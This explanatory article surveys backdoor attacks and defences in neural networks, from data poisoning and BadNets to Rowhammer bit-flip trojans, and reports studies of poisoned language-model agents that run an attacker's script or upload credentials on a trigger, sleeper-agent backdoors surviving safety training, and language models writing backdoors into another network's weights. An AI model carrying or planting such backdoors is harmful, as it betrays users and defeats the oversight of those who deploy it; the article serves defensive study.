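# Poisoning-based and non-poisoning-based backdoors in neural networks

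## What is a backdoor, and how does the survey classify the ways one is planted?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that an attacker has chosen or computed. On all other input the network behaves normally. Many authors call a backdoor a trojan. Few organisations build a network wholly by themselves. Most download training data, rent computers from a cloud company or start from a model that someone else has trained, and each supplier has an opportunity to interfere. Research on backdoors grew rapidly from 2017, after BadNets, an attack that made image classifiers misread stop signs and other images. Most public cases have been academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by IARPA,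 the research agency of the US intelligence services. Reese and colleagues know of no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Its architecture determines which operations it performs and in what order. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in those operations, and a large network has billions of them. During training, a program repeatedly shows the network labelled examples, measures its error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. During inference, the trained network takes a new input and produces an answer without changing its weights. Engineers do not usually write weights by hand, and they cannot tell what a network will do by reading them, so unwanted behaviour can go unnoticed.

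Suppose a classifier sorts pictures from a car's camera into 43 kinds of traffic sign, and an attacker wants it to read any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants for every input with the trigger. If the classifier labels 970 out of 1,000 stickered signs of other kinds as speed-limit signs, the attack success rate is 97%. Benign accuracy is the share of ordinary signs, without stickers, that the classifier gets right. The attacker needs this to stay high too, because the owner will test the classifier on ordinary signs and would notice a drop.

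Let f be the classifier, x an image with true label y, G(x) the same image with the trigger added, and t the target label. Benign accuracy is the probability that f(x) = y. The attack success rate is the probability that f(G(x)) = t, taken over images whose true label is not already t. Both definitions apply however the backdoor was planted. One way to plant it is to add poisoned samples to the training data, for example stop signs that carry the sticker and the label "speed limit". The network then learns to associate the sticker with that label while it learns its normal task. With 400 such pictures in a training set of 40,000, the poisoning rate is 1%.

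Two other kinds of attack resemble backdoors. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool an untampered network, and the attacker computes the alteration by studying or querying the finished network. Classical data poisoning corrupts the training set to make the network worse in general, so a test on ordinary images exposes it. A backdoor can be hard to tell from an adversarial example by looking at the network from the outside. Reese and colleagues point out that either one may be the cause when a patch on an image makes a network fail, and detectors in the IARPA programme often raised false alarms over models that were merely inaccurate.

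### The survey and its two classes

The terms "poisoning-based" and "non-poisoning-based" follow *Backdoor Learning* by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), a survey of attacks and defences that deals mainly with image classification. It first appeared as a preprint in July 2020 and was revised until 2022. Although it came out in print in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2024, it only covers literature up to around the start of 2022.

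Li and colleagues classify backdoor attacks by how the backdoor gets into the model. In a poisoning-based attack, the model learns the backdoor from poisoned samples during training. All other attacks are non-poisoning-based. An early version of the survey also counted an attack as non-poisoning-based if the attacker did not activate the backdoor directly through an altered input. This allowed the class to include a design in which hidden companion software rearranges the network's weights when the trigger appears. The early version described four non-poisoning attacks individually, while the published version divides the class into two branches.

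Weights-oriented attacks change a network's weights directly. The attacker takes a working sign classifier and alters some of its weights until the sticker has the intended effect. The change can be made in the model file or, with bit-flip attacks, in the memory of a running computer. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) studies whether a language model can edit a backdoor into another network's weights without task examples, running the network, or computing gradients, the slopes of the error that training uses to adjust weights.

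Structure-modified attacks add or replace parts of the network. For the sign classifier, the attacker might attach a small network that detects stickers. It has no effect on ordinary signs but overrides the main network's output when it finds a sticker. Tang and colleagues' TrojanNet works roughly like this.

The division between poisoning-based and non-poisoning-based attacks is still in use. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes known backdoor strategies as either poisoning the training set or manipulating the weights or architecture, and then proposes an attack that does neither. But knowing that an attack doesn't poison data gives a reader little idea of how it works. Editing a model's weights leaves its architecture unchanged, whereas a structural attack changes the architecture and can leave every original weight as it was.

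### Who controls what

Whether an attacker can use a given route depends on what the victim has handed over. Li and colleagues describe three scenarios.

In the dataset scenario, the user downloads pictures of traffic signs and trains the classifier on them. The attacker controls only the pictures, so the defender can clean the data, change the training procedure, repair the trained model or screen its input images.

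In the platform scenario, the user sends clean pictures, a chosen architecture and a training schedule to a platform, the company that owns the computers. A dishonest platform can secretly change the pictures and the schedule. Li and colleagues assume it cannot change the architecture, because the user would notice. The user does not see the training. After getting the model back, the user can, for instance, train it a little further on some trusted pictures.

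In the model scenario, the user obtains a finished classifier. The attacker has controlled the data, training, weights and structure but cannot control inference, so the user can still process each camera image before passing it to the classifier. The user can also modify the model if they have the model file, but not if they only send images to someone else's server.

The attacker's control increases from the dataset scenario to the model scenario, while the defender's decreases. An attack that needs only poisoned data therefore works in all three scenarios, and a user who also holds the data can still use a defence that needs only the finished model file.

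| Attack | Third-party dataset | Third-party platform | Third-party model | Model already running on the victim's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning-based | Possible | Possible | Possible | Only if the model keeps learning |
| Weights-oriented | Not possible | Possible before the platform returns the weights | Possible | Possible |
| Structure-modified | Not possible | Not possible if the user checks the structure | Possible | Possible |

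The entry for structural attacks on a platform rests on the assumption that users notice a changed architecture, but there is evidence against it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers spotted a sub-graph injected into a network. Automatically comparing the returned model's architecture with the one the user sent would be much safer than just looking the model over.

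In the table's last column, a user trains a clean classifier on clean data and installs it, and an intruder then alters it in place. The survey's three scenarios leave this case out, since in all of them the attacker acts before the user has a working model. Yet Li and colleagues do mention that backdoors can enter at the deployment stage, and they cover bit-flip attacks, which need this situation. The omission matters because the attacker needs a different kind of access. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks on the speed and availability of models, notes that hardware faults require physical access to the victim's platform or a presence on the same machine, such as a program on a shared cloud server. Inspecting the model on delivery is too early to catch the change, but an owner who kept a copy of the original weights can compare the running model against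 them, unlike the buyer of a ready-made model.

### A lock and a key

To explain defence, Li and colleagues compare a backdoor attack to opening a door with a key. The attack works only if the model contains a backdoor, the input contains a trigger, and the two match, so a defender can stop it by preventing any one of these conditions.

The easiest option is to keep the trigger from matching the backdoor by altering every image before it reaches the classifier, for example by shrinking or flipping it. Earlier work by Li and colleagues had found that when a trigger is a fixed pattern, a slight change in its appearance or position can make the attack much less effective. This defense removes neither the sticker from the picture nor the backdoor from the model, but the altered sticker no longer activates the backdoor.

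To remove the trigger, the defender screens inputs during inference and rejects or purifies the suspicious ones. In one test, the defender overlays other images on the input and checks whether the predictions change. The overlays make an ordinary stop sign unrecognisable, so the predictions vary, but the model may keep classifying a sign with the trigger sticker as "speed limit".

Most of the methods in the survey try to remove the backdoor, and they fall into five families:

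- Model reconstruction modifies the suspect model, for example by retraining it on clean samples or cutting out neurons that stay inactive on ordinary input.
- Trigger synthesis, also called trigger inversion, searches for a small pattern that forces the model into one label, and then uses that pattern to find and suppress the backdoor.
- Model diagnosis trains a second classifier to tell infected models from clean ones. It counts as removal because the user declines to deploy an infected model.
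- Poison suppression changes the training procedure so that poisoned samples have less influence.
- Training-sample filtering throws the poisoned samples out before the model learns from them.

The early version of the survey matched each family of defenses to a scenario. It listed image preprocessing, model reconstruction, trigger synthesis and model diagnosis under the use of a third-party model, and poison suppression under the use of a third-party dataset.

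Li and colleagues state that existing defences mostly aim at poisoning-based attacks; the early version left out "mostly". This limitation comes from the methods, since the three conditions in the lock-and-key comparison hold however the backdoor got into the model. Poison suppression and training-sample filtering act on the training process or its data, so they can't stop an attacker who edits the finished weights. Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee under stated assumptions, but the work that introduced them treats the whole training procedure as one function and bounds the effect of small changes to its inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover edits made after training. A user can run reconstruction, synthesis or diagnosis on any model whose file is available, but these methods may not work on edited models, because researchers designed many of them around traces observed in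 models trained on poisoned data.

### Other ways to draw the line

Childress and colleagues give data, weights and architecture equal rank as places where an attacker can implant a backdoor, because backdoors differ in whether they survive retraining. Resetting the weights and retraining on clean data removes a backdoor stored in the old weights, whether the network learned it or an attacker wrote it in. A malicious branch in the network's architecture survives, because its routing was never stored in the weights. A defender can therefore use the three-way scheme to judge which repairs might work, whereas the survey's single class of non-poisoning attacks doesn't make that distinction.

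The IARPA programme TrojAI produced another grouping. In their literature review, Reese and colleagues sort attacks by injection mechanism into the same three categories: data poisoning, weight poisoning and architecture backdoors. For the programme's own test collection of 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, they use only two categories. They group poisoned training with direct weight editing, because both alter the weights, and treat architecture backdoors separately. Li and colleagues instead group weight edits with structural changes.

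The line TrojAI draws suits a buyer, because the programme assumed that an organisation acquires a model from outside and has little or no view of the training data. Whether the seller poisoned the data or edited the weights makes little difference to that organisation, which has to search the weights or look for the trigger either way. Reese and colleagues left architecture backdoors out of their tests, reasoning that a buyer can check the network definition against well-known published designs and demand a reason for any deviation. This check is sound if the buyer has a reliable reference and compares the model that will actually run, since a compromised compiler or export tool can add a branch after an earlier check. Leaving these backdoors out also means that TrojAI's detection results are not evidence about structural attacks. Childress and colleagues write that a 2024 round of TrojAI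 did contain structural trojans, but according to the programme's own report, the trojans it studied were in the values of the weights.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) classifies attacks by several criteria, including the stage of injection, the type of trigger and the labelling of the poisoned samples. The type of trigger doesn't show how the backdoor was planted. A yellow sticker can be the trigger in a model that was poisoned, edited or given an extra branch, so detecting the sticker doesn't show which supplier to distrust.

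That last question is easier to answer if attacks are classified by the attacker's access. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) separates adversaries who can only modify training data from those in the supply chain, who can change the weights or the training procedure. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) similarly distinguishes "model-supply" attacks from poisoning-based ones. Suppose an attacker trains a sign classifier on stickered stop signs and uploads the finished model. Under the survey's criterion this is a poisoning-based attack, because the network learned the backdoor from poisoned samples. But the person who downloads the model never sees those samples and cannot filter them. The threat to that person comes from the model's supplier, and the defences worth trying are those that need only the model and its inputs.

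## How does a backdoor enter through training, and what stops it?

Almost all later poisoning attacks build on BadNets, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker stamps a trigger on some training images, changes their labels to the target label, mixes them with clean images and releases the dataset. A victim then downloads it and trains a classifier as usual. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with the target label because doing so reduces the training error. A large network has enough capacity to learn this extra rule with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Gu and colleagues also tested the attack on camera images of a traffic sign with a post-it note stuck to it.

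The method doesn't depend on deep networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested it on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and the attack success rate never fell below 96%. Accuracy on the clothing pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, for a simple linear classifier at a poisoning rate of 20%.

### The attacker's objective

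Li and colleagues describe poisoning attacks on image classifiers with a single formula. Let D be the training set and D_s the part of it that the attacker poisons. The formula combines three quantities:

- The standard risk R_s is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong.
- The backdoor risk R_b is the share of triggered images that the model fails to assign to the target label.
- The perceivable risk R_p is the share of poisoned images that a person or a program can detect.

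The attacker looks for a trigger and a set of weights that minimise

R_s(D − D_s) + λ₁ · R_b(D_s) + λ₂ · R_p(D_s),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers, zero or larger, that set how much the backdoor and its concealment count.

Suppose the attacker poisons 2,500 of 50,000 images, a poisoning rate of 5%. Ordinary training counts all 50,000 equally, so its objective is the total number of errors, 47,500 · R_s + 2,500 · R_b. Dividing by 47,500 doesn't change which weights are best, and it gives R_s + (2,500/47,500) · R_b, or about R_s + 0.053 · R_b. A victim who trains on the mixed set therefore solves the attacker's problem with λ₁ = 2,500/47,500 and λ₂ = 0, which is BadNets. Real training uses a smooth measure of error instead of a count, but the arithmetic is the same.

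An attacker who supplies only the data raises λ₁ by poisoning more images, while one who runs the training can set it directly. Setting λ₂ to infinity gives the "invisible" attacks, whose triggers can change an image by no more than a small fixed amount.

### Triggers that break a defender's assumptions

If the attacker has changed the labels, a person who looks through the training set will see a stop sign labelled "speed limit" and may throw it out, even if the trigger is invisible. Clean-label attacks avoid this by keeping every label correct. In the version by Turner and colleagues, the attacker takes real speed-limit signs, distorts them slightly so that their natural features become harder to learn from, and adds the trigger. This makes the network more likely to rely on the trigger. Clean-label attacks usually succeed less often than attacks that change the labels.

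Many defences also rely on every triggered input containing the same pattern, because they search for one pattern that works on all images. Sample-specific attacks avoid this by using a different trigger for each image. In the version by Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker had to control the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A later attack needed only poisoned data. It used a neural network trained in steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures, to compute a faint pattern for each image.

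### How much poison a language model needs

Language models learn from so much web text that even a low poisoning rate implies a vast number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rate is the right measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training text. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

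The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and they did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining, the first stage of training, survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

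Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) ran that test with a more harmful behaviour. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, and the 0.6-billion-parameter agent did so on 13.1%. Documents that explained the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitations of a conversation, which reached 3.2% on the larger model.

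These results don't show that 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor an agent. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string of characters as the trigger and cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the attack's success rate on the large model fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single training run. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so we can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of the poisoning rate.

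*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their proportion in fine-tuning data. Its backdoor made an agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it usually learned it from about 1,000 or more. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often uploaded credentials without the trigger as well. The number of poisoned examples seems to determine whether a model learns a backdoor, but the number needed depends on the behaviour, and adding clean data is not a dependable defence.

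### Cleaning the data and the training run

A defender who holds the training set can look for poisoned samples before the final training. Spectral signatures, a method by Tran and colleagues, trains a network on the suspect data and records its internal features, the numbers it computes for each image. Within each class, the method finds the direction in which these features vary most. Poisoned samples tend to lie far out along this direction, because the network recognises them by the trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, rather than by the sign itself. The defender then deletes the samples that lie far out. Activation clustering, by Chen and colleagues, uses the same kind of features to split each class into two groups, then checks whether one of them is poisoned.

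Both methods need the training samples and a model that has learned from them, and both fail when poisoned and clean samples have similar features. Tang and colleagues showed that an attacker can make these features similar through target contamination. With a sticker as the trigger, the attacker changes the label of only one kind of sign and adds stickered signs of other kinds with their correct labels. The network then has to use the features of the sign as well as the sticker. Web text is also hard to filter at scale. Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and the poisoned documents in their work read like ordinary technical prose.

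Other defences leave the poisoned samples in the training data and try to stop the network from learning the backdoor. Hong and colleagues observed that poisoned samples produce unusually large gradients, so they limited how far any one sample could move the weights and added random noise. Another method relies on networks learning poisoned samples quickly. It picks out the samples whose error drops soonest and later trains the network to unlearn them. Strong data augmentation, such as pasting pieces of one image into another, damages the trigger during training. All of these defences require control over the training run. They become less effective if the attacker makes poisoned samples as slow to learn as ordinary ones, or chooses a trigger that survives the augmentation. Monitoring the overall error cannot replace these defences. Pallakonda and colleagues had four runs that ended with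 nearly the same error but had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

### Inspecting and repairing the finished model

A buyer who has only the model cannot assume that the poisoning rate was low. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most research uses rates of 5% or less, which suits an outsider who must avoid notice. A malicious model builder, however, can poison as much of the data as they like.

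Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, was the first defence based on trigger synthesis. For each label t, it searches for a mask m that selects which pixels to change and a pattern p to put there, so an image x becomes (1 − m) · x + m · p. The search minimises the model's error in assigning these altered images to t, plus a penalty on the size of the mask. The traffic-sign classifier has 43 labels, so it takes 43 searches. If "speed limit" needs only a small patch while the other 42 labels need changes to a large part of the picture, "speed limit" is suspicious. The defender can then add the recovered patch to correctly labelled images and retrain the model on them, or remove the neurons that respond to the patch.

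The original method needs the model's weights and some clean images, though later versions need only the model's outputs. The method looks for one small pattern and one unusual label, so it can miss a colour filter that covers the whole image, a trigger that differs for each sample, or an "all-to-all" attack, which shifts each class to the next and leaves no single label that stands out.

Fine-pruning, by Liu and colleagues, tries to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes neurons that stay mostly inactive, and briefly trains the rest on clean data. This requires the model's weights and a clean data set. Pruning relies on the backdoor sitting in neurons that ordinary images barely activate, so an attacker can defeat it by making the backdoor share neurons with the normal task. Further training alone can also fail. In a 2024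 study of "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models, and the behaviour persisted through standard safety training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data, the attacker cannot make it impossible to recover. Training turned a set of labelled examples into a model that follows the rule, so a defender with as many such examples can recover the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker cannot avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because training could not install it. But the defender must obtain inputs labelled as triggered or not, and these don't come with a suspicious model. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned images that the attacker has optimised with knowledge of a secret rule, and it doesn't show that the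 defender can remove the backdoor.

### What the TrojAI tests found

The IARPA programme TrojAI gave research teams models without telling them which had trojans. Reese and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random infected model above a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In weight analysis, a detector computes statistics from a model's weights, such as averages and eigenvalues, and compares them with those of models already known to be clean or infected. Trigger inversion works along the lines of Neural Cleanse. Both approaches have scores for these tasks:

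| Task of the tested models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Moving through a simple grid world | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a randomised world | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Weight analysis is fast and needs no input data, but it becomes less effective as models grow, because a backdoor in a large network can consist of many tiny weight changes. It works better when the infected model is a fine-tuned copy of a known original. Trigger inversion works better than weight analysis on large models but requires much more computation.

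Two teams scored 1.00 with it on a set of language models, which seems to conflict with the report's warning that such models make traditional detection obsolete. The test was probably too easy, because the infected models had memorised their trigger phrases so thoroughly that they always followed "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer".

Removal is harder. TrojAI scored repairs by "fidelity", the fraction by which the attack success rate falls multiplied by the fraction of normal accuracy that remains. A repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The best result on language models was about 0.52. On image classifiers, simple pruning also scored 0.52, while a system that corrects the network's internal activity as it runs reached at least 0.94. That system had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them infected, which few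 defenders have. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

The tests provide little evidence about backdoors planted without poisoning. The programme leaves out altered architectures. It reports scores by task, and its tables do not separate models with edited weights from trained ones.

### Screening inputs

Gao and colleagues' overlay test, described earlier, needs only the model's answers and a few clean images, so it can protect someone who uses a model over the internet. It detects a trigger only if the trigger still works when other images are laid over the input. A sample-specific trigger stops working under the overlay, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean image. Shrinking or flipping every image can also fail, because an attacker can apply the same changes to the poisoned samples so that the network learns to recognise the altered trigger. Another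 method, Februus, removes the region that most influences the prediction and uses a second network to fill the gap.

Screening is less useful when the trigger is something users need to write, such as a file path, because an agent can't do its work if a filter strips it out. Pallakonda and colleagues checked the agent's actions instead. A small classifier examined each command before it ran and passed the most suspicious ones to a language model, which judged whether the user's request justified them. Among 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the malicious commands were the same upload, though, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle other attacks.

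### Certified defences

Li and colleagues report that attackers later adapted their attacks to get past almost all defences based on observed traits of backdoors. Certified defences are meant to end this cycle of attack and defence with a proof. Most use randomised smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to the data, trains many models and takes a vote among them. If the winning label leads by enough, no change to the data below a certain size could have altered the result.

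Some certified defences train many models, each on a small random sample of the data, and let them vote. Suppose each of 1,000 models learns from 100 images drawn from a set of 50,000. If 10 images are poisoned, about 2% of the models see any of them, and so few votes can rarely change the outcome. If 2,500 are poisoned, more than 99% of the models see at least one, and the guarantee no longer offers any protection. The defender also has to control the training, spend the compute to train many models and accept that each is less accurate. Certified defences generally perform worse than uncertified ones because real attacks seldom stay within their assumptions.

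### Attacks that leave the samples alone

The survey also classifies as poisoning some attacks that may leave the stored training samples unchanged. Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing only the order in which the network sees its training data. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch, so the attacker picks batches of clean images whose combined effect on the weights resembles that of a poisoned batch. The survey lists this as a clean-label attack, but filtering the data would not detect it because every image and label is genuine. The defender would have to check how the training program draws its batches.

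Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tampered with the code that computes the loss. During training, their code makes copies of the clean images with the trigger added, and adds the loss on those copies to the normal loss. The network learns from poisoned samples, so the attack fits the survey's definition. But the samples exist only briefly in memory, and the data set on disk remains clean.

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and send a server only their weight changes, which the server averages. With 100 participants, a malicious one can multiply its change by about 100 so that averaging doesn't dilute it. The participant may have used poisoned data to compute the change, but the server never sees that data and can only inspect or limit the changes. Researchers disagree about how vulnerable federated learning is in practice.

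Kurita and colleagues attacked language models that other people download and fine-tune. They showed that backdoors in sentiment, toxicity and spam classifiers can survive the victim's own fine-tuning. The attack combines a direct edit to the weights with data poisoning. The attacker first replaces the trigger word's embedding with an average of the embeddings of words typical of the target label, then trains the model on poisoned text, with an added loss term that helps the backdoor withstand later fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues called this "weight poisoning". The survey discusses it among poisoning attacks, although its introduction lists it under transfer learning, separately from sample poisoning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by when they happen, and its scheme would place this one before fine-tuning,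 with other tampering in the model supply chain.

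## How is a backdoor written into finished weights, and what stops it?

The best-known attack on finished weights is Targeted Bit Trojan (TBT; Rakin, He and Fan, 2019). It is designed for a network already running on the victim's computer and changes some of the bits that hold the network's weights in memory. The attacker must know the network's structure and weights and have a small batch of ordinary images (128 in the main test).

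### How TBT chooses its bits

TBT alters the last layer of an image classifier. In ResNet-18, a common design, this layer receives 512 signals from the neurons before it. For each class, it multiplies every signal by a weight and adds up the results, and the class with the highest total becomes the answer. The attacker chooses the bits in three stages:

1. **Find influential neurons.** The attacker computes how strongly the error depends on each weight leading to the target class, and selects the neurons where this dependence is greatest.
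2. **Compute a trigger.** The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of a small patch until every selected neuron gives an output close to 10, a large value. In BadNets the attacker can pick any pattern, but here the network largely determines what the patch looks like.
3. **Find the bits.** On a private copy, the attacker trains only the selected weights, so that ordinary images keep their correct labels and images with the patch get the target label. The bits that differ between the old and new weights are the ones to flip.

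The third stage uses triggered images with false labels, as a poisoning attack does, but only to work out the edit. The victim's network never trains on them.

A single bit can matter a great deal because of how computers store numbers. TBT's targets hold each weight as an 8-bit whole number in two's complement, multiplied by a fixed step size. With bits b₇ to b₀, the whole number is

−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀.

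As an 8-bit signed integer, 5 is 00000101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4, but flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. The same flip turns −3 into 125. If the step size is 0.01, that weight goes from −0.03 to 1.25. A neuron that the trigger has driven to 10 then adds 12.5 to the target class's total instead of subtracting 0.3.

### The cost behind the headline

In their main result, Rakin and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 92% by flipping 84 of the 88 million weight bits in a ResNet-18. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the trigger covered about a tenth of the picture. Before the attack, the network's benign accuracy was 91.9%.

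| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Attack success rate | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.70% | 79.54% |
| 24 | 84 | 91.93% | 82.28% |
| 97 | 413 | 93.23% | 89.09% |
| 188 | 803 | 95.62% | 89.23% |

With 84 flips, the network's error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 8.1% to 17.7%, which an owner who kept measuring accuracy would probably notice. Keeping the drop in accuracy under three percentage points took 413 flips. The attack did worse on photographs of house numbers, where another network's accuracy fell from 99.56% to 73.87% and the attack succeeded only 73.81% of the time.

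### Can an attacker flip the chosen bits?

TBT uses Rowhammer to change bits in a running computer. Main memory holds each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it many times a second. A program that repeatedly accesses some rows of cells disturbs the neighbouring rows, and a few cells there can lose their charge before the next refresh. The program can therefore alter memory that it has no permission to write to.

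But the attacker can't choose which cells are weak, because that depends on small manufacturing differences that vary from chip to chip. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) objected in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* that earlier work had only simulated the flips in software and often assumed changes that real hardware does not allow. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate in *ROBBIN* that 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, and they call it "impossible" to line up TBT's bits with such cells.

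A rough calculation supports them. Memory comes in pages of 32,768 bits, so if 0.05% of cells are weak, an average page has about 16. The last layer of TBT's ten-class ResNet-18 takes up 5,120 bytes, or two to three pages. Those pages would have fewer than 50 weak cells in total, yet TBT needs 84 flips, all at exact positions.

Two attacks from 2025 overcome this objection because they flip only one bit. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents ONEFLIP, which works on networks that store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. It reverses TBT's order, choosing the bit first and then computing a trigger to suit it. In the paper's illustration, one flip doubles a weight from 0.75 to 1.5 and the trigger raises the signal passing through it from 0.1 to 10, so the contribution to the target class rises from 0.075 to 15. Ordinary pictures produce only a weak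 signal there, so the larger weight hardly affects them.

Averaged over four image data sets, ONEFLIP reached an attack success rate of 99.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. The attack needed both the bit flip and the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone succeeded 14% of the time and the flip alone 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) presents SOLEFLIP, which also flips a single bit but targets quantized networks, the kind with small whole-number weights that TBT attacked. Its average success rate was 98.9%, with no average loss of accuracy.

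ONEFLIP needs only one bit flip, but hammering a memory page can also flip its other weak cells. When Roy and colleagues tried ONEFLIP on three memory chips with sustained hammering, it worked well on the least vulnerable chip for a small network. On the most vulnerable chip, attack success fell to 66.7% and accuracy to 64.2%. Roy and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, ROBBIN, and chose the hammering intensity, so the comparison may be biased against ONEFLIP. ROBBIN first maps a chip's weak cells, then builds the backdoor from the flips that hammering will actually cause. It reached about 90% success on all three chips and kept accuracy above 83%, compared with 90–94% before the attack.

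The weight changes account for only part of that 90%. With no flips, ROBBIN's trigger alone caused one version of the network to put 62% of images in the target class, and another version 49%. To that extent the trigger works as an adversarial example, and the weight changes add the remaining 30 to 40 points.

All these attackers need to know the weights and run a program on the victim's machine. ROBBIN also requires time to map the memory chip beforehand. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the approach to graphics processors that share memory with the main processor, but its attacker must also be able to pause the victim's program twice at the right moments. Li, Meng and colleagues judged the practical risk low because many companies keep their weights secret and getting onto the same machine may be difficult. In SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, Qiang Zeng, who led that work, later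 called the risk high for an attacker with moderate resources, since companies publish the weights of many models and cloud customers share machines. His later view seems the better guide for a service that runs a public model on shared hardware.

### Language models as weight editors

An attacker who can write to the model file doesn't need Rowhammer, only an edit to the weights that creates the backdoor. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, a study from November 2026, tested whether a general-purpose language model can produce such an edit from written instructions. Each of five language models received a network's weights and a description of the trigger and target label, then edited the weights without running the network.

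The hardest target was a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, which sorted news articles into four categories. The backdoor was meant to make the model label any article ending with the word "flag" as sports. GPT-6 Astra's edit worked on all 1,710 test articles and changed 0.02% of the parameters. Training the same model on poisoned articles also gave 100% success, but changed 99.84% of the parameters. Accuracy on articles without the trigger was 94.79% in the original model, 94.50% after the edit and 94.02% after poisoning.

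The two percentages measure how widely the changes are spread, not how large they are or how much computing they took. Training changes nearly every weight, most of them very slightly. A defender who has the clean original can find either kind of change by comparing the files.

The other four editors, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi-V3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Tencent Hy4, failed on Qwen. Their success rates were between 0.88% and 3.45%, compared with 0.94% for the unedited model. Hy4 changed 11.3 million parameters to no effect. On ResNet-18 only Hy4 failed, although DeepSeek's edit cut benign accuracy from 91.96% to 69.47%. All five succeeded on a very small network that classifies handwritten digits, where Astra needed to change only six parameters.

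These were three small networks with one trigger each, and the study has no complete record of failed attempts, so it can't show how often a request would succeed. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li, Liu and colleagues ran several attacks under the same conditions and found that weight edits which had worked on earlier language models had less effect on modern open ones. Astra's result shows that a capable editor can backdoor a small network without the specialised algorithms, but it doesn't yet show that the editor can do this to a large model.

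### A network hidden behind a permutation

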